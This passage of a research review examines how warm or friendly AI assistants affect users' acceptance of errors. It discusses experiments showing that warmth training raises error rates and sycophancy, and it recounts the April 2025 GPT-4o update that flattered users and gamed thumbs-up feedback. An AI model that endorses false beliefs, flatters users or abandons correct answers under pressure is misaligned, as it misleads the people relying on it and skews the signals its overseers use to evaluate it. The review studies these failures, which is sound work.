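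Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the coefficient for right answers was almost the same size (0.66, p = 0.057). Two similar estimates on either side of the 0.05 cut-off are not evidence that warmth affects agreement with right and wrong answers differently. It is simpler to suppose that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Even this general effect is uncertain, because the coefficient for all answers together was 0.47 and was not significant (p = 0.077).

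Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones, from response bias, which is how ready they are to accept any answer. A table of earlier research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an experiment that measured both, using a difficult quiz and a chatbot's politeness as the cue. The table classifies it as a study of reliance, not verification. Warmth in *The Decision to Verify* seems to have changed people's response bias but left their sensitivity about the same.

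How much harm extra agreement does depends on how often the assistant is right. The experimental chatbot was wrong half the time, so extra agreement led people into errors about as often as it led them to right answers. With an assistant that is right 95 times in 100, extra agreement would usually help, but it could still be dangerous if one of the five wrong answers concerned a dose of medicine.

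Warmth did not detectably lower people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (−0.29, p = 0.35), which seems odd if they were accepting more of its errors. Part of the explanation may be that each question had four options. People who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick one of the other two wrong ones, so some of those who accepted its answer because of its warmth would have been wrong anyway.

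#### Why checking may not help

People agreed more with the warm chatbot without checking detectably less, which suggests that they check its answers and still agree. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people become unsure when their search results contradict the chatbot, and that its warm manner then makes them more likely to accept its answer. Opening more ordinary websites had no detectable effect on whether people accepted a wrong answer (0.11, p = 0.50).

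The choice of questions partly explains why checking failed. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from search results, using the most common misleading answer to each question. One question asked which South American country has the greatest plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but anyone who looked it up might have found a Wikipedia page that ranks Venezuela higher, as the chatbot did. Checking helps more when the second source is clear. The label on a bottle of tablets is easier to interpret than a dispute over plant counts, so the experiment may exaggerate how often checking fails on questions about medicines.

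Other research is divided on how much checking helps. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Degachi and colleagues cite work in which people who clicked the links in a language model's answers were more accurate and relied on the model more appropriately. In their own study, some participants drew the wrong conclusion even from correct information. Another reached the right answer from false information. The chatbot had wrongly said that the risk begins at 600 milligrams of caffeine, and the participant decided that 500 was risky too because it is close to 600. A tester who records only final answers would wrongly conclude that this participant had caught the chatbot's error.

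The second route remains an inference, because Yazan and colleagues don't report agreement separately for people who checked and people who didn't. Warmth may have mostly affected the 63 participants who never opened an ordinary website and who often had to choose between the chatbot's answer and their own hunch. In the formula above, that would raise *u* and leave *a* unchanged.

When the researchers asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, only seven of the 199 mentioned its warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot. Warmth may have influenced people without their noticing, as Yazan and colleagues believe, or its influence may have been weak. The overall pattern resembles the results of the shower foam studies by Linne and colleagues, in which the type of source changed how much people agreed with a review but did not reliably change how closely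 they examined its arguments.

#### When the assistant contradicts experts

A warm manner had the opposite effect in *Personalized to Persuade*, for which Yazan and colleagues analysed responses from 407 people in the UK. Participants read about Harborview, a fictional city that wants to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for risks to the project, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which used a fixed set of arguments to claim that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they made the decision and rated the experts again.

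The assistant was either neutral or warm. When warm, it praised the question and used a few emojis. It also either kept its explanations general or tailored them to the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 points | 58% |
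| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% |

With general explanations, warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive (p = 0.031). With tailored ones, the warm assistant was about 4 points more persuasive than the neutral one, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.235). Averaged over both kinds of explanation, warmth lowered persuasion by less than 2 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.431). The tailored explanations, where warmth did not reduce persuasion, may be closer to the products people use, because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can store details about their users and adapt their answers.

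The 7-point figure is fragile. The researchers calculated that an effect would have to be at least a third larger than the one they found for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When a study of that size does find a smaller effect, it tends to overestimate the effect. The warm answers were also easier to read, and the effect of warmth was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for readability.

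Yazan and colleagues offer some untested explanations. Judging a flood budget calls for accuracy, and the neutral assistant may have seemed colder but more competent. Praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. Emojis may have made the assistant seem less able, as emoticons do in formal settings. Warmth did not significantly change the trust ratings, so none of these effects appeared there.

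Warmth did not detectably change decisions either. Among people who initially approved the budget and then heard the general arguments, 41 of 68 switched to rejecting it with the neutral assistant and 42 of 73 with the warm one. The true effect of warmth on the switching rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 19 percentage points to a rise of 13, so this result doesn't rule out the moderate increase in the assistant's influence over people's choices that *The Decision to Verify* found.

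The assistant seems to have influenced people considerably, whatever its manner. Across all four versions, 57% of the people who had first sided with the experts changed their decision, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget later accepted it. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the study can't show how many would have changed their minds just by thinking it over.

The study's main limitation on the question of checking is that neither side of the argument was right, so nobody could accept an error. The city was also fictional, so participants had nothing to look up. The study shows how warmth affects people's response to an argument, which is only part of how it might affect their response to a false statement about a dose.

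### Why the three experiments disagree

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect of friendliness on checking | Effect on agreement | Route it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues, *The Decision to Verify* | Warm or neutral chatbot, 199 people | None detected, though a sizeable fall is possible | More agreement with wrong answers, and probably with right ones | Checking and still agreeing, by inference |
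| Yazan and colleagues, *Personalized to Persuade* | Warm or neutral assistant, 407 people | Not measured | Less persuasion with general arguments, no detectable change in decisions | Neither |
| Degachi and colleagues | Friendly or scientific persona, 57 people | More page loads, no clear difference in links opened | None detected | Neither, and weak evidence against not checking |

Some of the disagreement comes from what other information participants had and when they saw it. In *The Decision to Verify*, people saw the chatbot's answer first and could then compare it with whatever search results they found themselves. In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants had already read the experts' view and made a decision before the assistant argued against that view. An assistant that praises the user while it undermines the experts can easily seem to be selling something. One of Zhang and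 colleagues' listeners suspected the same of an overly friendly voice.

Uncertainty may also matter, an explanation that Yazan and colleagues suggest but did not test. The quiz questions were obscure and had conflicting sources, so people often had little to go on, and small cues could decide their choice. The flood budget was unfamiliar too, but participants had both sides' arguments in front of them and nothing to lose from a bad decision.

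The disagreement could also be due to chance. The main findings about warmth in the two Yazan studies have p-values of 0.030 and 0.031, and each study included many tests, so either finding could fail to replicate.

*The Decision to Verify* deserves the most weight, because it alone combined answers known to be wrong, a neutral chatbot for comparison and a record of searches outside the conversation. But it is a single study of one kind of warmth. Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.66, so both seemed fairly friendly. The two differed only in wording and emojis. A voice has no emojis, and a pleasant tone might not have the same effect as telling people they have asked an amazing question.

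### Answers that people hear

Speech makes checking harder, however warm the voice is. A reader can go back to a number and compare it with the label on the bottle, but a listener has to remember it or ask again. A listener also cannot skim a long answer for the part that matters or click on a source the assistant mentions. To check a claim, the listener has to pick up a phone and search for it, and may already have misremembered it. Speech could therefore lead people to accept more errors, because fewer may start to check and those who do may look up the wrong thing.

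The best evidence on spoken answers concerns how well people notice errors. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants got short answers to questions such as what to do if you meet a wolf. Some watched a video in which Alexa spoke the answers, some watched ChatGPT type them out, and some read them as a Wikipedia page. The content was the same in each format. Half the answers were accurate, and the rest contained factual mistakes or contradictions, such as advice to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice you.

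People rated the accurate answers as more credible than the faulty ones, but the gap was smaller when they heard the answers than when they read them on a static page (p < 0.001 in the first experiment and p = 0.008 in the second). The effect was small, with the interaction between format and accuracy accounting for about 3% of the variation left over after other effects in the first experiment and 2% in the second. Removing the brand names made no difference, so the result doesn't depend on what people think of Alexa or Wikipedia.

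Here, people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas warmth in *The Decision to Verify* appeared to make them agree more with both. If both findings hold for voice assistants, a warm voice could make listeners more likely to accept an answer and less likely to notice its flaws. No one has tested whether a warm voice does both.

Listening may be only part of the cause. In the second experiment, people were about as poor at spotting errors when ChatGPT typed the answer as when Alexa spoke it (p = 0.67), although in the first experiment they did better with the typed version (p = 0.02). Anderl and colleagues conclude that hearing instead of reading and the feeling of a conversation both contribute. Participants felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when an assistant spoke (3.41 out of 7 in the first experiment) or typed (3.72) than when they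 read a static page (2.49).

That feeling went with higher credibility ratings, and so did enjoyment. A warm voice might well increase both, so there is some reason to expect it to make answers more believable. But the researchers did not vary these impressions directly, so they can't say whether the impressions cause belief. Enjoyment can't explain why speech did so well, since people in the first experiment enjoyed the spoken answers least. They also found them harder to follow.

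When the researchers asked how trustworthy each source was overall, people ranked the online encyclopedia first, but they found the same passage more credible when an assistant delivered it. People may therefore believe what Alexa tells them even if they say Alexa is less reliable than Wikipedia.

A written chat can gain trust in a similar way. In *To Trust or Not To Trust*, Gupta, Basu and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to find the one student house in Delft that met a given set of requirements. Half used a text chatbot and half used a web form, with the same recommendation system in both. The system recommended the right house to some people and a random wrong one to others. Participants trusted the chatbot more than the form whether or not the recommendations were accurate. The chatbot didn't speak, so the study tested the effect of conversation without a voice. Gupta and colleagues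 also cite a study of self-driving cars in which people trusted a spoken interface and a touchscreen to a similar degree, although those who used speech were more satisfied and more confident.

To isolate the effect of listening, researchers need to give people the same conversation either to read or to hear. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, which concerns information that a source leaves out, describes an experiment of this kind. People chose a restaurant after reading or hearing the same exchange with Google Assistant, or after seeing screenshots from the review site Yelp. An earlier experiment in the paper found that a conversational format can influence which option people choose. Omissions are a particular risk with speech because assistants keep spoken answers short. A listener who hears a correct dose without the warning about other sedatives has little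 reason to check, because nothing they heard was false.

#### The missing experiment

No experiment found so far varies how warm a voice sounds and also logs whether listeners check what it tells them. Anderl and colleagues collected some data on checking but used Alexa's ordinary voice throughout. In their first experiment, 44 of 600 people admitted looking facts up. That share did not differ detectably between the spoken, typed and static versions (p = 0.47), but with only about 15 such people per version, the test could easily have missed a version that halved the rate of checking. The researchers then excluded all 44, so the experiment's credibility results cover only people who said they had not checked.

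Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of warmth. Their listeners chose a false option more often when they heard it in a friendly voice, but the researchers didn't record any checking, so we can't tell whether the listeners erred because they checked less. They also cite work by Dubiel and colleagues (2024) on whether a voice's fidelity, roughly how natural it sounds, affects decisions. Fidelity is separate from warmth, since a natural-sounding voice can be cold.

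Until someone runs the missing experiment, the formula gives some idea of where a friendly voice could do most harm. Suppose that 7% of listeners check, about the share who admitted doing so in Anderl and colleagues' first experiment. As before, 90% of the others and 30% of checkers accept a wrong answer. About 858 of 1,000 listeners then accept the error. If a friendly voice halves the amount of checking, the total rises by about 21. If it doesn't change checking but raises acceptance among people who don't check from 90% to 95%, the total rises by about 47.

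The 7% comes from an online study in which participants had no stake in the answers, and people may well check more when they are about to take a medicine. But where checking is already rare, a friendly voice can't reduce it by much, and most of the danger comes from how readily people who don't check believe what they hear. A tester who measures only checking would miss that effect.

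## Whether a model trained to be warm makes more errors

Yazan and colleagues gave their warm and neutral chatbots the same wrong answers. But a company that wants a friendlier assistant usually trains or instructs the language model that writes the answers, and this may change the answers as well as the manner.

Any loss of accuracy from warmth training would happen in the language model, before anyone hears the reply. The warmth-competence model describes how people judge others, so it does not by itself predict such a loss. The compensation effect can make listeners doubt a warmer assistant's ability even when the evidence of ability is equal, so those doubts would be correct only by coincidence.

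### The Oxford experiment

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained warm versions of five language models and compared their errors with those of the originals. The models were Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

For training data, the researchers chose 1,617 conversations from a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. The conversations were spread evenly over six kinds of request, such as factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, validation and informal language, while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the new replies, which means they trained it further to answer in the same way.

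The researchers measured warmth with a program that estimates whether a text is more likely to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new models warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training material and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes.

The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Models answered in their own words, GPT-4o marked the answers, and humans checked a sample of the marking. The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43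 points.

In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 percentage points for the increase in errors. All four test averages are below 10, so that range must describe the worse combinations of model, test and user message. The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changes the range to "10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which is a relative increase. A model whose error rate rises from 10% to 17% has a 7-point increase but makes 70% more mistakes. The paper's average relative increase was about 60%.

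In one published example, a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were authentic. An original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while its warm counterpart replied that there were lots of differing opinions. The user had not expressed any doubt, so agreement with the user does not explain the warm model's answer.

The researchers also added a remark to each question, such as a statement of the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer ("I think the answer is London"). The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

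| What the user added to the question | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.24 |
| How much was at stake | 7.42 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
| Sadness alone | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Wrong guesses from users caused errors in the original models too, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to endorse them. Comparing 11 points with 7.43 suggests that about a third of the extra errors in that row came from sycophancy, and that the warm models would have made the rest anyway. The figure for sadness is a concern for voice assistants because someone who asks about melatonin at two in the morning may well mention feeling sad.

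A rough calculation compares this with the effect on listeners. Suppose an assistant gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and listeners accept 66% of its errors, as in the earlier melatonin example. They then accept 132 wrong answers. If warm training raises the error rate by 7.43 percentage points and listeners behave as before, they accept 181. If the answers stay the same but a friendlier manner raises acceptance to 72%, they accept 144. The acceptance rates are invented, but on these figures the change in the model adds about four times as many accepted errors as the change in the listeners.

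### Is warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning a model on any style can weaken some of its earlier abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks for this. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

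For the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. The comparison is imperfect because a cold rewrite also teaches a model to be direct, which might improve accuracy and hide some damage from the training itself. The researchers also had to train the cold GPT-4o more gently than the warm one to keep training stable.

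They also tried making those three models warm without training, by asking for warmth in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with training, but when users stated false beliefs it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A prompt does not alter the model itself, so damage from fine-tuning can't explain these losses.

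#### The missing neutral version

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the experiment also needed a comparison model trained on the same kind of conversations with unedited replies. They built a larger version of the training set, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after training on unedited replies and on warm ones.

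| Model | General knowledge: unedited / warm | Misconceptions: unedited / warm | Medicine: unedited / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2 / −6 | −9 / −9 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −14 / −5 | −3 / −2 | −10 / −9 |

Training on the unedited replies lowered scores by 6.3 points on average, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. If warmth caused most of the drop, the second figure should be clearly larger. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the training material, which is long and varied chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

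This is a serious objection to applying the Oxford figures to small models. It is weaker for larger ones, because the cold versions of Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o were trained on the same chats as the warm versions and lost little or no accuracy. Shi and colleagues also trained on ten times as many conversations, which may have done more general damage and hidden a smaller effect of warmth. They tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, whereas the Oxford models answered in their own words and so had more room to hedge.

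Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected a rise, because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer between 94% and 96% of the time before any training. They did test the effect of emotion by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, but only with models from a second round of training, described below. Across the same three subjects and two models, these remarks lowered the original models' scores by about 1 point and the warm-trained versions' scores by about 2. The effect is much smaller than the Oxford result for sadness, though it is averaged over all four emotions.

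The two sets of results are compatible if small models lose accuracy under almost any retraining on these chats, while larger ones lose it mainly when the retraining makes them warm. Neither team ran the experiment needed to check this, which would train separate copies of a large model on unedited, warm and cold replies, then ask all three the same open questions with and without false beliefs.

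#### Where the link might come from

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that one possible origin of the errors is human writing, which language models learn from. People often soften hard truths to spare someone's feelings, so training a model to use warm phrases may also strengthen the evasions that accompany them. This fits the result for sadness, because people tend to be gentlest with someone who is upset.

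The other possible origin is human ratings. Companies often train models to produce replies that users or paid raters prefer, and raters may prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. The Oxford warmth training used no ratings, so at most it amplified a tendency to agree that the models already had.

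None of the controls separates these two explanations. Giving warmth training to a model that has never learned from ratings could separate them. If the model still became less accurate, ratings could not be the whole cause.

GPT-4o may also have softened some facts when it rewrote the replies, so the warm models learned from worse answers. The researchers compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Even if all 50 were faithful, as many as 6% of the rest could have contained altered facts. But models also lost accuracy when they were only prompted to be warm, which involved no rewritten replies, so altered facts can't explain all of the errors.

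### Training for warmth without the errors

Shi and colleagues ran a second round of training with 4,803 examples from subjects that matched their tests. They trained one version of each model to be warm throughout and another to suit its tone to the subject: direct for mathematics and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm towards users seeking agreement, and warm for emotional support.

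The uniformly warm models now lost only about half a point on the three factual subjects, while the models with varied tones lost about 2 points. Matching the training to the task seems to have protected factual knowledge better than varying the tone did. But on a test of honesty, which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models' scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. The models with varied tones scored 42%, 51% and 62%. Both versions learned from the same user messages, so the difference is evidence that indiscriminate warmth makes a model less honest. Shi and colleagues nevertheless say in their abstract that warmth is not the root cause of lost reliability.

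The small factual losses may also reflect how little warmth the models gained. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, the uniformly warm versions' scores changed by +0.14, −0.39 and +0.09 points, compared with +0.81, +0.05 and +0.94 after warm training on the ordinary chats. The uniformly warm versions did better on other measures of empathy, but a training method that preserves accuracy only because it adds little warmth would not solve the problem.

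In a preliminary experiment, Shi and colleagues rewarded a model directly for empathy instead of giving it replies to imitate. It became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. This was one run with one small model, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it showed the familiar pattern under a different training method.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, rewrote both sides of the training conversations, making the users' messages blunt and sceptical and the replies warm and calming. A model trained this way sees many examples of warmth towards a difficult user, and fewer in which warmth means going along with the user. For all four models they tested, the trained version gave harmful answers less often than the original and used warmer wording.

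The tests covered safety and broad knowledge, which declined modestly, but not whether the models corrected false beliefs. One example also shows how a warm refusal can be evasive. When a user asked for a way to torture someone, the model apologised and said it wasn't sure what the user meant. That response is safe, but a listener who asked about a dangerous dose would need to be told no plainly.

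Researchers can also look for the link inside a model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and some traits correspond roughly to directions in that space. Pushing the numbers along such a direction while the model writes, which is called steering, can strengthen or weaken the trait. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that the directions for warmth and sycophancy overlap in Llama 2, a small model from 2023.

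Steering the model away from sycophancy cut its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding steering towards warmth by the ordinary method brought warmth back only to 30. A method that first makes the two directions independent brought it back to 43, with sycophancy at 51.5. The separation was therefore partial, with about a third of the original warmth still missing. Steering towards warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged at 84.5, but the score was already high and had little room to rise.

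### Current frontier models

The most capable model in the Oxford experiment was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. None of the work described here repeats the experiment on a leading model of 2026, so it is unknown whether warm training would make such a model less accurate. There is evidence on the related question of whether today's models can avoid sycophancy and still be kind.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that were current in September 2026. A simulated user held conversations of five messages and five replies with each model. In one scenario, a user anxious about a performance review pressed the model to justify manipulated test data. An automated judge scored sycophancy and coldness separately. Coldness meant ignoring or distorting what the user had shared, or overriding the user's choices. Each model failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64%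 of the relevant scenarios, while seven of the eight failed the coldness test in 5.5% or fewer.

Pulipaka and colleagues then told the models to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures dropped from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its coldness failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy dropped from 64.4% to 7.4% and coldness rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. In a third prompt, the researchers requested both firmness and proportionate warmth. Astra's sycophancy rate was then 8.2% and Gemini's 24.9%, and neither model became colder than it had been at the start. The researchers had tuned this prompt against their own marking scheme, so it may work less well elsewhere.

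These results suggest that the two traits tend to move together, but not in a fixed ratio. With no special instructions, Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were about equally sycophantic (26.2% and 27.4%), yet Grok failed on coldness 26.4% of the time and Astra 0.9%. However, the study measured how models behave under social pressure, and a model that resists pressure well could still get a dose wrong when nobody is pressing it.

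Anthropic reported a similar tension in December 2025. It had asked its models to continue older conversations in which Claude, its assistant, might have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Anthropic attributed the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus.

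Later training seems to have reduced sycophancy. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then wrote training scenarios based on how users push back, and the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often on relationships in a stress test. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scenarios caused the improvement, since much else had changed between the models. In a later assessment, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more replies that were discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

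According to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier in August 2025 and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The change was subtle, with touches such as "Good question", and OpenAI's statement did not cover factual errors. A little warmth may well be harmless in a strong model, but the evidence does not show that the same is true of a smaller model that a company has retrained to be an affectionate companion, which is much closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

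### What carries over to speech

In many voice assistants, one program transcribes the question, a language model writes the answer and another program reads it aloud. Changing only the last program doesn't change the words, so an error such as a wrong dose is the same in a kind voice as in a flat one. But a setting that a company calls a "voice" can also change the instructions to the language model, as the engaging voice did in the trial by MIT and OpenAI. The Oxford results on prompting would then apply.

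Other systems use a single model that takes in sound and produces speech directly. Tone and wording then come from the same process, so training the model to sound warmer might also change what it says. Such a model may also detect sadness in a user's voice. If that has the same effect as sadness expressed in writing, the model would make more errors even with sad users who never mention their feelings. Both ideas are extrapolated from results with text.

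Existing tests of sycophancy in speech concern what a model hears. In *Hearing is Believing?*, Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026) built a set of 4,319 multiple-choice audio questions. After a model answered, they challenged it, suggested another answer or asked again with a misleading assumption. They counted how often it abandoned a correct answer.

One comparison tested three models or model families on arithmetic problems and moral questions, and varied whether the question and the misleading remark were written or spoken.

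| | Written remark | Spoken remark |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | 14% of right answers abandoned | 18% |
| Spoken question | 19% | 42% |

The models behind these averages differed widely. When everything was spoken, Qwen2-Audio abandoned 80% of its right answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned 20.5%. Gemini's rate was only 3.6% when everything was written, so speech affected the stronger model too. A company that tests its assistant by typing could therefore badly underestimate how easily callers can persuade it to abandon a correct answer.

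The count of abandoned answers includes any change from right to wrong, and not all of these changes are sycophantic. A model that has retained only part of a spoken question may guess again, and Yao and colleagues think weaker retention of the audio contributes to the effect. For two kinds of misleading remark, they also counted how often the new answer matched the user's suggestion. It matched more than 60% of the time in 14 of 18 combinations of model and test, so most of those changes probably followed the user.

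The way the user spoke made little difference to sycophancy. Background noise from a café or a forest had no consistent effect, and slower speech reduced sycophancy only slightly. Training on 5,000 examples reduced it much more in all three models trained this way. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers scored the option each one chose, not how it sounded. They did not train a speech model to sound warm, so the Oxford experiment still has no spoken equivalent. Until there is one, a tester can ask an assistant the same questions in its plain and friendly settings, transcribe the replies and check both sets for accuracy.

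## What outside auditors can miss

An AI's voice doesn't affect its score when auditors check a transcript against an answer key. But outside auditors, such as regulators, researchers and consumer groups, usually also use ratings, complaints, recordings, and the usage figures and test results that companies give them. A likeable voice can make much of this evidence look better than the answers deserve.

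### Seven kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Can a likeable voice distort it? | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | No, if the key is fixed before the test | Errors on questions nobody thought to ask |
| Transcript | Not through tone, though friendly wording remains | How certain the answer sounded |
| Recording | Yes, because the auditor hears what the user heard | Whether the user believed the answer |
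| Human ratings | Yes | Errors the raters did not notice |
| Automated judge | Not through tone if it reads text, but wording might sway it | Approval that the reply only implies |
| Complaints | Yes | Errors that users accepted |
| Usage figures | Yes | Why people keep coming back |

Scoring against an answer key is the best protected from the influence of a warm voice, because someone decides what counts as wrong before hearing any replies. For the melatonin question, a marker only has to compare two numbers. Scoring open-ended replies is less protected. If the assistant says that two tablets is slightly more than usual, but that you know your own body best, the marker has to decide whether that is an error, and may be more lenient after hearing a kind voice say it than after reading it. Markers should therefore work from text, without knowing which version of the assistant produced it.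 Audits should also include questions from users who sound upset or state a false belief, since the models trained for warmth in the Oxford experiment made the most extra errors on those.

Recordings are the only evidence of tone, but an auditor who listens to them can be charmed by the voice just as a user can. One way around this is to have one group grade the text of the answers and another judge how they sound.

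Since users can't report errors they miss, a fall in complaints after an update could mean either that there are fewer errors or that users notice fewer of them. Usage figures are just as ambiguous. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to last longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is only a correlation, but an auditor who took long conversations as a sign of quality would have rated some very harmful ones highly.

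### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI misread signals like these even though it had much more data than any outside auditor. It released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

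In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In the update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

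Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it.

The only warning came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said this model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured it. The company gave more weight to the good numbers from users than to the testers' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

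The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked because the test wasn't independent of the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings, then judged it by counting those ratings. If the model had learned to please people at the expense of accuracy, that fault would have helped it do well on the test.

User feedback still had some use. OpenAI monitored usage and internal signals, including feedback, for two days after the full release, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version the next day. OpenAI doesn't specify which signals revealed the problem. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, so even a small share of them could produce many complaints about an obvious fault. They might not have noticed a subtler one, such as a slight increase in wrong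 answers about medicines.

During the A/B test, when the signals looked healthy, the update may have met the working definition of an interface too agreeable to be audited. It no longer met that definition once the signals had worsened enough for OpenAI to act. This is a guess, because nobody measured accepted errors at either stage.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help, but a user can be satisfied for months with an assistant that is wrong about things the user never checks. A few days later, OpenAI announced changes that dealt with the problem more directly. It would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was experts' impressions and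 the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had not explained the changes well enough in its release notes. A regulator who had tested GPT-4o at the start of April would have had results for a version that was later replaced under the same name. OpenAI said it would announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

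### Why users reward agreement

Experiments on personal advice help explain why the A/B test looked good. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts affirming what a user has done as sycophancy, as well as agreeing with factual claims. The researchers began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case. Eleven AI models, tested between March and August 2025, sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

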